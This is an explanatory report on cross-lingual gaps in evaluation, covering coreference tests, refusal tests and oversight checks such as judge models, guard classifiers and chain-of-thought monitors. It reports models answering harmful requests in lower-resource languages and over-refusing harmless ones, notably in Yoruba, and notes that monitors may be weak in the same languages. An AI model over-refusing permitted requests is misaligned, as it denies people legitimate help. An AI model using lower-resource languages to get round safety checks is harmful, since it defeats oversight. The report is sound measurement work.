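# Cross-lingual gaps in safety evaluation: from coreference tests to refusals and oversight checks in lower-resource languages

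## What do coreference tests, refusal tests and oversight checks measure?

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. People use these models in many languages, but researchers test them mostly in English. A cross-lingual gap is the difference between a model's score in English and its score on the same test in another language. The gap may be in understanding, which translated puzzles about pronouns test, or in safety, as when a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Swahili. Swahili is a lower-resource language, meaning that little text in it is available for training.

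### Pronoun puzzles

Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same thing, as a noun and a later pronoun often do. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is identical in both versions, so a reader needs some knowledge of what stops an object from going into a container to work out what "it" means.

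A pair like this is called a Winograd schema, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed a collection of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge, as a test of machine understanding that would be easier to mark than the Turing test. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history and explain the purpose of the twin sentence in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will get one twin right and the other wrong. Since the test uses one twin chosen at random, the program's expected score is 50%. The same is true of a program that relies on any other clue that does not depend on the word that changes. Levesque's rules also excluded pairs in which the changing word gives the answer away by itself. For example, if some women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant,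 "they" must be the women because pills cannot be pregnant. If a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can pick the car just because "racing car" and "fast" often appear together in ordinary text.

Good Winograd schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the first collection, managed about three an hour, and the set that researchers usually report on has only 273 sentences. In the 2016 competition, no system did much better than chance. Three years later, a system reached 90.1%. Kocijan and his co-authors, several of whom had helped to build or promote the challenge, concluded that solving Winograd schemas is no surrogate for common-sense reasoning. Douglas Hofstadter had given Davis roughly the same warning in a 2011 email.

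The system that reached 90.1% had trained on *WinoGrande*, a much bigger set of puzzles. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to write twin sentences and replaced the pronoun with a blank to be filled by one of two names or nouns. In one item, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, and the model has to choose which of them had less time to get ready for school. The workers wrote 77,000 questions. Three other workers checked each one, and about 53,000 passed.

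Then came a filter against word associations and subtler giveaways, which the team named AfLite. It works as follows:

1. Train a language model of the time, RoBERTa, on 6,000 of the questions, discard those questions, and use the trained model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 very simple classifiers on random portions of these lists, and record how often they guess each held-out question correctly.
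3. Remove the 500 questions that the classifiers find easiest, provided they get them right at least 75% of the time, and repeat until too few questions qualify.

If such crude classifiers can answer a question, it probably contains a pattern that has little to do with common sense. In one pair that the filter caught, William used the beginners' climbing wall and Jason the advanced one because "he" was weak (or, in the twin sentence, strong). A classifier can solve the pair by matching the negative word to the negative half of the sentence.

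Only 12,282 questions passed the AfLite filter. The full WinoGrande release has 44,000 questions, the number usually given as the size of the test, but most of them are training data, to which the team added back the questions AfLite had rejected. The test set has 1,767 questions and the validation set has 1,267. The test set's answers are not public, so researchers generally report results on the validation set, as *WinoWhat* (2025) explains. For a score near 80% on 1,267 questions, sampling error alone is about two percentage points in either direction, so a small gap between two languages may be due to chance.

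Filtering also made the test less symmetric. About a third of the questions left after filtering had lost their twin, so it is no longer strictly true that every shortcut must fail half the time. The two answers are still equally common in the validation set, and random guessing still scores 50%. Sakaguchi's team also trained models on only the words next to the blank and after it, and these models scored close to chance. RoBERTa scored 79.1% with the full sentence. Humans scored 94.0%, but this figure uses the majority vote of three crowd workers on each question, so the average person may score lower. OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 87.5% by 2023.

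A good score on Winograd-style puzzles is limited evidence that a system handles pronouns well in general. In *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, Porada and Cheung (2024) tested whether a system that beats another on such puzzles also beats it on ordinary text. They compared general language models, mostly from Meta's Llama family, with programs built specially for coreference on eleven English datasets, five made up of constructed puzzles and six of pronouns from sources such as news and conversations. The language models did better on the puzzles, but the specialised programs did better on certain pronouns in the natural text. The ranking of two systems can therefore reverse between datasets even when the task is always coreference and the language is always English.

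### From scores to gaps

The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy in English minus its accuracy in another language on matched items, that is, on the same questions in translation. For a hypothetical model that scores 85% in English and 65% in Swahili:

accuracy gap = 85 − 65 = 20 percentage points

This makes the loss look milder than it is, because a model that understood nothing would still get half the questions right. Chance-corrected accuracy is the share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score that the model covers. With two options it is (accuracy − 50) / 50:

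English: (85 − 50) / 50 = 0.70; Swahili: (65 − 50) / 50 = 0.30

The model has lost less than a quarter of its English score in raw accuracy, but more than half after correction for chance. The correction also allows comparison between WinoGrande and four-option tests, where guessing gives 25% and the formula becomes (accuracy − 25) / 75. It assumes that a model's guesses are spread evenly across the options. A model that is biased towards a wrong answer, or replies in a form that the scoring program cannot read, can score below zero.

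### How much text is there in a language?

Studies of cross-lingual gaps usually sort languages into tiers by the amount of training text available. Developers rarely publish what their models trained on, so *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) instead uses each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Languages above 1% count as high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% as medium-resource, and those below 0.1% as low-resource. Common Crawl computes these shares with an automatic detector that recognises 160 languages, and counts each document under its main language.

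An older scheme, from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), sorts languages into six classes, from 0 ("The Left-Behinds") to 5 ("The Winners"). The classes depend on how many labelled datasets two large catalogues list for a language and how many Wikipedia pages the language has. Labelled datasets contain texts along with the answers a program should learn, such as translations. Class 0 has 2,191 languages, 88% of those in the classification, while Class 5 has seven.

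The two schemes rank languages in mostly the same order, as the examples below show. The study by Aziz and colleagues includes all of these languages, and Joshi and colleagues assign each one a class.

| Share of Common Crawl | Languages, with their class in Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Japanese (5); Dutch, Italian, Russian (4) |
| 0.1% to 1% | Korean (4); Hebrew (3) |
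| Below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic (2) |

Korean shares a class with Dutch and Russian in one scheme but is a tier below them in the other, so a finding about "medium-resource languages" may depend on which scheme is used. Other papers suggest further ways to classify languages. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for adjusting the Joshi classes by the size of a language's Common Crawl data. *BYOL* (2026), which proposes a way of adding languages to existing models, points out that the Joshi classes predate modern language models. It re-sorts languages by word count in a cleaned web collection, with "low-resource" running from 5 million to 2 billion words. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analyzed 150 papers that mention the term "low-resource" and found limited consensus on what qualifies.

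All these measures are proxies, and they are even less direct for safety. They estimate how much text in a language a model could have been trained on, but they don't count how many examples of refusing a harmful request its developers supplied in that language. A model could in principle have plenty of text in a language and almost no refusal examples.

### Refusal tests

In a refusal test, researchers send a model a fixed set of harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and label each response as a refusal or not. They then repeat the test with the same requests in other languages. The refusal gap is the refusal rate in English minus the rate in the other language. If a model refuses 90% of the requests in English and 40% in Amharic, the gap is 50 points. Refusal rates need no correction for chance because they have no guessing level and range from 0% for a model that never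 refuses to 100% for one that always does. A 20-point refusal gap is therefore not directly comparable to a 20-point accuracy gap.

A refusal rate on harmful requests is nearly meaningless unless the model is also tested on harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe on the harmful set. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. Aziz and colleagues tested for both, using 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests per language in 23 languages. One of their models was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In Sinhala, it refused 41.4% of harmful requests and 11.6% of harmless ones. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% and 39.8%. The gap of under 4 points in Yoruba shows that the model refused requests there almost without regard to whether they were harmful, even though the harmful set alone makes it look slightly safer in Yoruba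 than in Sinhala.

Some responses, called unclear, neither refuse nor help. When prompted in a language it handles badly, a model may write something incoherent or off topic, or reply in the wrong language. If a study uses only two labels, an incoherent reply to a request for a weapon will usually count as a failure to refuse, even though it wouldn't help anyone get one. Such replies can account for part of a refusal gap.

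### Four kinds of oversight check

In large studies, a judge model usually assigns the labels. This is a language model that reads another model's responses and marks them as, for example, refused or complied. Judge models are one kind of oversight check, meaning any process that inspects a model's inputs, outputs or reasoning for harm or misconduct.

Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as their judge, and its labels matched human labels on 92.5% of 600 examples. It mislabeled non-refusals as refusals more often than the reverse. Such errors can shrink the measured gap between languages. For example, if a judge wrongly marks 10% of non-refusals as refusals and makes no other mistakes, a true refusal rate of 90% in English is measured as 91% and a true rate of 40% in Amharic as 46%, so a gap of 50 points shrinks to 45. If the judge is less accurate in Amharic than in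 English, its errors can distort the gap further, in either direction.

A guard classifier is a separate model that runs while people are using the main model. It flags harmful requests before they reach the main model, or harmful responses before they reach the user. Its mistakes have immediate effects, either letting through harmful content or blocking harmless content.

During training, a reward model scores candidate responses, and the language model learns to produce the kind that score well. If the reward model gives a polite refusal and a harmful answer in Khmer about the same score, training doesn't favour the refusal, and the error carries over into the finished model.

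The remaining kind of check is chain-of-thought monitoring. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a human or automatic monitor reads it for signs of harm or misconduct. This works only if the monitor understands the language of the reasoning and the reasoning contains those signs.

All four checks rely on a human or automatic reader, and the automatic readers are language models or closely related systems. These may well be weaker in the same languages as the model being tested.

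### Understanding and conduct

A coreference test measures a narrow kind of understanding, while a refusal test measures behavior. The central question here is whether we can infer anything about a gap between languages in refusals from a gap in coreference, and there are reasons to expect either answer.

A model has to understand a request to refuse it for the right reason, so one that cannot follow a simple Amharic sentence about a trophy and a suitcase would probably struggle to tell a harmful Amharic request from a harmless one. But spotting that a request concerns explosives may take only a word or two, far less than working out which of two objects is too large, so a model might fail at pronouns and still refuse reliably. A model might also resolve every pronoun yet answer harmful requests, because its safety training was mostly in English and did not carry over. Weak understanding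 can also limit harm, since a model that barely writes Yoruba will not give good instructions in it.

Aziz and colleagues describe two possible reasons why a model answers a harmful request in a lower-resource language. It may not have recognised the request as harmful, or it may have recognised this and failed to act on it. The response looks the same in both cases. A coreference score could plausibly help predict the first kind of failure, but it is much harder to see how it would predict the second.

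## How far does accuracy on coreference tests fall outside English?

Comparing coreference gaps with refusal gaps requires coreference scores in many languages, and for years there were very few. Researchers wrote or translated Winograd schemas by hand, one language at a time: Japanese in 2015, French in 2017, Portuguese in 2019, Russian and Mandarin Chinese in 2020. Most of the sets were small, and each team used its own format.

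Tikhonov and Ryabinin (2021), in *It's All in the Heads*, pooled existing collections into a single test in six languages. Each sentence had to have one marked pronoun and two candidate answers that both appear in it word for word. They repaired by hand some of the sentences that did not meet this requirement and dropped the rest, about 29% of the total. This left 2,325 questions in English, 83 in French (down from 214) and 16 in Chinese. Chinese had so few because the 2020 Mandarin collection uses questions about a sentence instead of a marked pronoun, which did not fit the format.

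With 16 questions, one answer moves the score by more than six points. The languages also have different questions, so subtracting the French score from the English one doesn't give an accuracy gap on matched items. The models of the time could barely do the task in any language. Tikhonov and Ryabinin had XLM-R-Large, a multilingual model, pick the candidate it rated more probable in place of the pronoun. It scored 58.8% in English and between 56.3% and 61.7% in the other five languages.

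Fine-tuning on English schemas alone raised the same model's accuracy to 81.4% in Japanese and 70.6% in French, so much of what it learned from English carried over. Tikhonov and Ryabinin also argued that the network uses the same few attention heads to resolve coreference in every language. Attention heads set how much each word in a sentence draws on every other word, and XLM-R-Large has 384 of them. A simple classifier trained on English, using only the five heads that mattered most across all six languages, averaged 66.3% on the other languages, almost the same as with all 384. However, five heads picked at random averaged 63.9%, so the evidence for a special set of heads is rather weak.

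Another test is Wino-X (Emelin and Sennrich, 2021), which *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models* (Yehudai, Cattan and colleagues, 2023) describes and uses. Wino-X consists of WinoGrande sentences containing "it", selected so that the two candidate nouns have different grammatical genders in German, French or Russian. In French, for example, the word for "trophy" is masculine and the word for "suitcase" is feminine, so a translator has to choose between "il" and "elle", and the choice shows which noun the translator linked to "it". Wino-X has 3,774 sentences for German, 2,988 for French and 2,238 for Russian.

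Yehudai and colleagues counted how often translation systems gave the pronoun the gender of the correct noun. The best system averaged 46.2% over the three languages. That looks worse than guessing, but systems could avoid choosing between the nouns by using a neutral pronoun. One system used a neutral pronoun such as "es" in 68% of the German translations the researchers checked, although only 22% of the nouns were neuter. A low score on Wino-X may therefore reflect how a system tends to translate pronouns rather than a misreading. Wino-X also tests reading English and writing French, which is a different skill from reading French.

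### WinoGrande in 11 African languages

Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues published a much better measurement, *Bridging the Gap*, in December 2024. They had 3,674 WinoGrande questions translated into Amharic, Bambara, Igbo, Sepedi, Shona, Sesotho, Setswana and Tsonga, which together have over 160 million speakers, and added existing translations in Afrikaans, Zulu and Xhosa. Because all the languages share the same questions, the differences in scores are accuracy gaps in the strict sense.

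For each of the eight new languages, the team hired freelancers for three jobs:

1. A translator put each question into the target language.
2. An independent validator checked every translation and corrected the errors.
3. Two evaluators graded each corrected version as good, incorrect but understandable, or completely wrong.

Translators and validators could use machine translation as long as they checked its output. Validators changed 4.9% of the questions in Sesotho and 65.3% in Shona, a range so wide that it probably reflects differences between the workers as well as between the languages. At least one evaluator called the final translation completely wrong in 5.3% of cases, and both did in 0.2%.

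The team then tested nine models "five-shot", meaning that each prompt contained five solved examples before the real question. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best. Its scores appear below, along with the share of its English above-chance accuracy that survives in each language. For the average language, the calculation is:

English: (83.9 − 50) / 50 = 0.678; average: (64.8 − 50) / 50 = 0.296; share kept: 0.296 / 0.678 = 44%

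| Language | GPT-4o accuracy | Share of English above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83.9% | 100% |
| Afrikaans | 79.7% | 88% |
| Shona | 69.5% | 58% |
| Zulu | 68.3% | 54% |
| Sesotho | 67.4% | 51% |
| Xhosa | 65.9% | 47% |
| Setswana | 64.7% | 43% |
| Sepedi | 64.1% | 42% |
| Tsonga | 62.6% | 37% |
| Igbo | 60.7% | 32% |
| Amharic | 59.4% | 28% |
| Bambara | 50.2% | 1% |
| Average of the 11 African languages | 64.8% | 44% |

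Sampling error on a test of this size is two to three points either way, so the order of languages with close scores, such as Setswana and Sepedi, is not meaningful. The score for Bambara, a language of Mali, is indistinguishable from guessing. Afrikaans, which descends from Dutch and is a fairly close relative of English, is an outlier at the top. Without it, the average falls to 63.3% and the share kept to 39%. The seven Bantu languages, from Shona (highest) to Tsonga (lowest), score within seven points of one another.

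Alhanai and colleagues also ran the same models on Belebele, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, and on three medical sections of MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. Each question in both tests has four options, so guessing gives 25%.

| Test | GPT-4o in English | Average of the 11 languages | Raw gap | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 83.9% | 64.8% | 19.1 | 44% |
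| Belebele | 95.9% | 76.0% | 19.9 | 72% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 89.8% | 70.6% | 19.2 | 70% |
| MMLU college medicine | 84.4% | 66.6% | 17.8 | 70% |
| MMLU virology | 60.2% | 48.2% | 12.0 | 66% |

After correction for chance, GPT-4o's accuracy clearly falls most on WinoGrande, although the drop in raw points is no larger than on reading comprehension. A likely reason for the larger corrected drop is that a reader who gets the gist of a passage can often rule out some of the wrong answers, whereas the answer to a WinoGrande question may depend on one word.

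Some WinoGrande questions also seem odd in other cultures. In one, Patricia and Jessica disagree about the song "Sandstorm", and one of them buys a ticket to a jazz concert. The evaluators judged 74.2% of the translated questions typical of what a native speaker might say and 20.6% possibly strange, incoherent or disrespectful. The rest were poor translations. GPT-4o scored 3.3 points higher on the typical questions on average, though the difference ranged from −0.6 in Xhosa to 12.6 in Shona. The odd questions are only about a fifth of the total, so removing them would raise the average score by less than one point and leave nearly all of the 19-point gap.

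### When a score cannot fall any further

Only GPT-4o and the slightly older GPT-4, which averaged 60.9%, did much better than chance in the African languages. GPT-3.5 and six open models, whose weights anyone can download, averaged between 49.1% and 51.2%. The open models were near 50% in almost every African language. The clearest exception was Cohere's multilingual model Aya 23, which reached 56.5% in Afrikaans.

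This is a floor effect. When a test is too hard, scores bunch at the bottom and no longer distinguish weak ability from none. On a two-option test the floor is 50%, the score expected from guessing, so a model that understands a little of a language may score the same as one that understands none of it.

Near the floor, the accuracy gap mostly depends on how good the model is in English:

| Model | English | Average of the 11 languages | Raw gap |
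|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 64.8% | 19.1 |
| Aya 23 | 68.7% | 51.2% | 17.5 |
| Phi 3 Mini | 64.7% | 50.7% | 14.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.0% | 50.4% | 1.6 |
| Aya 101 | 49.5% | 50.5% | −1.0 |

The gap between a model's accuracy in English and in the African languages doesn't show how well it does in either. GPT-4o had the largest gap of the five models but was by far the best of them in the African languages. Aya 101 had little or no gap because it could not do the task in English either.

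Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored exactly 50.4% in nine of the 11 languages. If it had guessed at random on each question, its scores would have varied by a point or more between languages. It most likely chose the same option for nearly every question, whatever the language.

A chance-level score on WinoGrande also does not prove that a model cannot read the language. Aya 101, a model built to handle 101 languages, averaged 58.4% on Belebele in the same 11 African languages, more than twice the chance score. It evidently understood much of what it read, but its WinoGrande scores did not reflect this. Scores that stay at chance in every language cannot predict refusal rates that vary between languages.

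All nine models date from May 2024 or earlier, and several generations of stronger ones have appeared since, so the figures don't describe the best current systems. Within the study, the average for the African languages rose from 51.2% for GPT-3.5 to 60.9% for GPT-4 and 64.8% for GPT-4o, across versions spanning about six months. There can also be almost no gap between English and another language. Five proprietary models averaged 87.8% on an Estonian WinoGrande and 88.2% on the English one. But Estonian results are weak evidence about Bambara, for which there is much less text.

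More training data in the target language also helps. Alhanai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, the strongest open model in their comparison, on parts of the translated tests. Scores rose by an average of 5.6% in the language of the training data and 2.9% in other languages. The choice of examples mattered nearly as much. GPT-4o rated the questions for usefulness, and training on the top third gave results 5.4% better on average than training on the bottom third.

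### Coreference across whole documents

A Winograd puzzle supplies the pronoun and two candidates for what it refers to. In ordinary text, a reader has to notice every expression that refers to someone or something and keep track of them over many pages. Researchers test this with full-document coreference, in which a system finds these expressions (called mentions) and groups together those that refer to the same person or thing.

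The CRAC workshop on computational models of reference runs a yearly contest in coreference resolution. The 2025 contest used 22 corpora (collections of annotated texts) in 17 languages, according to *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2025). The organisers consider Winograd-style tests an "overly narrow view of coreference resolution" because they concentrate on common sense in carefully constructed sentences. The 2026 contest had 27 corpora in 19 languages and more long literary texts, according to *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026).

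In some languages, the systems must also identify pronouns that have been left out. In one Spanish sentence in the data, a train driver saw a car on the track "e intentó frenar" (and tried to brake). There is no word for "he" before "intentó" because the verb ending makes it unnecessary. The system has to insert a placeholder for the missing subject and group it with the driver.

The main score, CoNLL F1, is the average of three measures. Each is an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the system's output is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the system found). Take this invented text:

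"Anna met Maria at the clinic. The doctor apologised because she was late and thanked her for waiting."

Suppose the correct groups are {Anna, the doctor, she} and {Maria, her}, and a system wrongly puts "she" with Maria. Its groups are then {Anna, the doctor} and {Maria, she, her}.

- MUC counts links between mentions. The correct answer needs three links, two for Anna and one for Maria. The system also makes three, of which two are right. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so the F1 score is 0.67.
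- B³ works through the text mention by mention. For "Anna", the system's group contains two of the three correct mentions, so recall is 2/3, and nothing that doesn't belong, so precision is 1. Averaged over all five mentions, both come to 0.73.
- CEAF-e pairs each of the system's groups with one correct group and measures the overlap, as twice the number of shared mentions divided by the total number of mentions in the two groups. Both pairs here score (2 × 2) / 5 = 0.80.

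The average is 0.73, which the organisers would report as 73. They count a mention as found if the system has identified its main word, and they leave out anything mentioned only once, such as the clinic. Guessing would score about 50% on WinoGrande but not on this measure, so a 73 here is not comparable to 73% on WinoGrande.

The organisers rank systems by their average score across all the corpora. In 2025, CorPipe, a set of specialised programs from Charles University in Prague, scored 75.84, almost 13 points more than the best system built on a large language model, which scored 62.96. In 2026 the gap was under three points, with CorPipe at 77.11 and the best language-model system at 74.32. The corpora changed between the two years, but the organisers retrain the same simple baseline system each time. The best language-model system beat that baseline by 12% in 2025 and by 36% in 2026.

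The 2026 winner among the language models was a version of Google's Gemma 3 that Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau fine-tuned for the task (*Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026*). Another team prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with detailed instructions and a few examples from each corpus, without further training. The model scored 46.19, below the baseline's 54.54.

### Why the scores do not line up across corpora

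Unlike in the African WinoGrande study, English does not have the highest scores in the results on individual corpora. Scores can also differ widely between two corpora in the same language. The table shows a selection of the 27 corpora.

| Corpus | CorPipe, best version | Gemma 3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Russian, RuCor | 86.2 | 82.6 |
| English, LitBank | 85.3 | 85.4 |
| Spanish, AnCora | 85.3 | 78.3 |
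| French, LitBankFr | 82.5 | 80.2 |
| Hindi, HDTB | 78.4 | 76.8 |
| English, GUM | 77.4 | 76.9 |
| Turkish, ITCC | 73.5 | 73.1 |
| French, Democrat | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Korean, ECMT | 70.3 | 68.8 |
| Latin, CorefLat | 62.6 | 58.7 |

These scores don't show that CorPipe is better at Russian than at English, because the corpora are not translations of one another. They include news, novels, Bible texts, Wikipedia articles and transcribed conversations, so a difference in score may be due to the kind of text. It may also be due to the amount of training data, since most of the systems learned the task from these same corpora, which range from about 25,000 words in one of the Hungarian corpora to more than a million in one of the Czech corpora.

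Different teams also annotated the corpora under different rules. The two French corpora, LitBankFr and Democrat, both contain mostly literary prose. LitBankFr's annotators marked only certain types of thing, such as people, places and vehicles, while Democrat's marked every referring expression. As a result, LitBankFr has 13.6 mentions per 100 words or punctuation marks, and Democrat has 27.9. Across all the corpora, the figure ranges from 8 to 38.

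Bourgois and colleagues found that a small model trained on all the corpora at once learned a compromise between their annotation rules. It marked 28% too few mentions in Democrat and 64% too many in LitBankFr, so it would have lost points on both even if it had interpreted every sentence correctly. Further training on each corpus separately raised the average score by 8.15 points. Small corpora gained the most, about 34 points for Latin and 35 for Ancient Hebrew. Unfamiliar annotation rules may also explain part of the poor result for Claude Haiku, which was given only a few examples from each corpus.

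The corpora also treat missing pronouns inconsistently. Speakers of Hindi and Korean often drop pronouns, but the Hindi and Korean corpora do not mark the gaps, so systems do not have to resolve them as they do in Spanish, Czech and Turkish. Novák and colleagues add that the Czech annotation rules make missing pronouns harder to resolve, although Czech itself is not considered harder than Hungarian or Turkish in this respect.

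Latin came last in the table partly because of a software fault. The baseline had scored only 6.8 on it, so the organisers investigated after the contest and found that their conversion program had ignored one of the two ways in which the Latin annotators recorded groups of mentions. With the program corrected, the baseline reached 37 in a preliminary test. The organisers expect other systems to improve substantially too, though they think Latin may remain difficult because the texts span several centuries and include both prose and plays.

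The contest includes none of the 11 African languages. Its low-resource languages are mostly ancient ones, such as Old Church Slavonic and Ancient Hebrew, which hardly anyone will use to send a chatbot harmful requests.

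## How much of a measured gap comes from the translated test?

Most tests in languages other than English are translations of English tests. A faulty translation can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its command of the language, and the drop then looks like part of the accuracy gap. Pronoun puzzles are especially easy to break in translation, because the grammar has to allow both answers while the meaning rules one out.

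### How a pronoun puzzle breaks

Wino-X relies on grammatical gender to test translation systems, but the same feature would ruin a Winograd schema meant for German readers. Kocijan and colleagues give the example of a shovel ("Schaufel", feminine) and a rake ("Rechen", masculine). The translator has to render "it" as either "sie" or "er", and the pronoun's gender shows which noun it refers to.

Translation can also remove a clue. If a man lifts a girl onto "his" shoulders, the English word shows whose shoulders they are. The French version in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (2016) has "ses épaules", which could mean his or hers, because French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner.

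WinoGrande has a blank instead of a pronoun, but other words in the sentence may still have to agree with whatever fills the blank. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025) describes an item that machine translation spoiled in this way. A girl on a date eats less beans than meat because "the _ made her full", and the model must choose "beans" or "meat". In English, "made" goes with either noun. The translation used "tegi", a form of "made" that goes only with a singular noun. "Oad" (beans) is plural, so only the correct answer, "liha" (meat), fits the grammar. A model could therefore get the item right without knowing that people fill up on whatever they eat more of.

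The human translators rephrased the sentence so that the girl became full *from* the food named in the blank. Estonian expresses "from" with a word ending, so the options became "ubadest" (from the beans) and "lihast" (from the meat). The verb no longer has to agree with the missing word, so both options fit grammatically.

Other faults make an item harder:

- **A word has a narrower meaning.** In one item, the speaker prefers their own necklace to a friend's bracelet because one of the two is "cheap". The English word suggests poor quality, which points to the bracelet. Its Estonian equivalent, "odav", mostly means low in price, which could be a reason to prefer the necklace. The human translators chose "maitsetu" (tacky) instead.
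- **The options are in the wrong case.** Estonian nouns have 14 grammatical cases. Machine translation usually put the answer options in the dictionary form, whatever the sentence required. In an item about a sticky remote control, "because of the water" needed "vee", but the option was "vesi".
- **The facts change.** In one English item, Jessica's dog bites Christine's cat. In the machine translation the cat bites the dog, but the official answer stays the same.

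*Recovered in Translation* (2026) reports that translating test items without their context can cause inconsistencies and grammatical errors, particularly in lower-resource languages. Some translation faults raise scores and others lower them, so measuring the overall effect requires comparing the scores with those from a careful translation.

### Human and machine translation in Estonian

Ojastu's team translated all 1,767 questions in the WinoGrande test set into Estonian. A master's student in translation studies wrote the translation and revised it with a professional translator. They gave the characters Estonian names throughout and localised 53 items more thoroughly, for example by replacing a cactus in the desert with a juniper on an island. They also found 89 English items that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, and fixed these in the Estonian version. Two other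 team members then answered the Estonian questions and agreed with the official answers 95% and 92% of the time, close to the 94% that Sakaguchi and colleagues reported for humans in English.

For comparison, the team made two machine translations, one using GPT-4o with a short, generic prompt and the other using GPT-4.1 with a detailed prompt. The detailed prompt included instructions about number, case and twin sentences, along with solved examples and a list of Estonian names in all 14 cases. The team then tested twelve models in English and on each Estonian version.

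| Average accuracy | English | Human translation | Machine, short prompt | Machine, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five proprietary models | 88.2% | 87.8% | 81.4% | 81.1% |
| Four larger open models | 80.3% | 74.8% | 68.9% | 69.6% |
| Three small open models | 55.7% | 55.7% | 54.8% | 54.0% |

The proprietary models show a gap of about seven points on machine translation, but only 0.4 points on the human translation. The larger open models lose 5.5 points on the human translation, about half of what they lose on the machine translations. Among them, Qwen 2.5-72B drops from 83.4% to 71.4%, while Gemma 3-27B gains a point. The small models score so close to the 50% floor in English that their scores can't fall much further.

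The 5.5-point figure is too low because the team corrected the 89 faulty items only in Estonian. The breakdown for the larger open models shows this effect. It excludes eight items that both annotators found undecidable and uses the machine translation made with the detailed prompt.

| Items | Number | English | Human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable in both languages | 1,617 | 81.3% | 74.7% | 70.7% |
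| Corrected in Estonian | 89 | 56.5% | 73.0% | 44.9% |
| Localised | 53 | 88.2% | 80.7% | 78.5% |

On the corrected items, the models did 16.5 points *better* in Estonian, since the English versions were still broken. Each group contributes to the overall gap in proportion to its size:

- comparable items: 6.6 × 1,617 / 1,767 = 6.0
- localised items: 7.5 × 53 / 1,767 = 0.2
- corrected items: −16.5 × 89 / 1,767 = −0.8

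The total is 5.4, which matches the reported 5.5 apart from rounding and the eight missing items. The 6.6 points on comparable items is the fairer estimate. Ojastu and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the proprietary models, but if the corrections helped those models equally, their true gap would be a little over one point, not 0.4.

The gap on the comparable items is 10.6 points with machine translation, so poor translation accounts for 4.0 of them. The student who had made the human translation checked every comparable item and found that the detailed-prompt version had changed the meaning of 191. The models scored 9.1 points lower on those items than on the human translation. They scored only 3.3 points lower on the 1,426 items that kept their meaning, but these are so numerous that they account for about three of the four points. Removing every outright mistranslation would therefore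 leave most of the loss in place. The team did not check the translations for grammar or naturalness, but wrong case endings and stilted phrasing are likely causes of the remaining loss.

Similar losses appear in other languages. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied five English tests that the translation service DeepL had translated into other European languages. In one French item, "Wrong", meant as a moral judgement, had become "Faux", which means factually incorrect. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on items with a translation error, after the team controlled for faults in the English question and for whether the model could answer it in English. The errors changed models' scores much more than their ranking, so they matter less for choosing between models than for measuring a gap between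 two languages, which depends on the scores themselves.

### French school maths

A translated test can be unfair even when humans translated it and its answers are unambiguous numbers. MGSM, a widely used test, consists of 250 school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.6% and 82.4%. Both models did far better in Swahili than in French, even though French has much more training text.

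Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, traced most of this to two faults in the test. First, some translations changed the arithmetic. In German, a discount on "every second glass" became a discount on each additional glass, and a question about how many girls were not in the scouts lost its "not". Second, the program that extracts the final number from a model's answer deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point, as in English. French uses a comma for decimals and can use a full stop for thousands, so the program would turn "2.000" (two thousand) into 2 and "18,00" (eighteen) into 1800.

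Peter and colleagues repaired the questions and the scoring separately, and then together:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| French, original test | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| French, new scoring only | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| French, corrected questions only | 90.4% | 88.0% |
| French, both repairs | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| English, both repairs | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The French gap shrank from 15.2 points to 0.8 for Gemini and from 17.6 to 1.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5's remaining gap amounts to three questions out of 250. In Bengali, new scoring alone raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 45.2% to 86.4%, mainly because the old scoring program had not handled Bengali digits.

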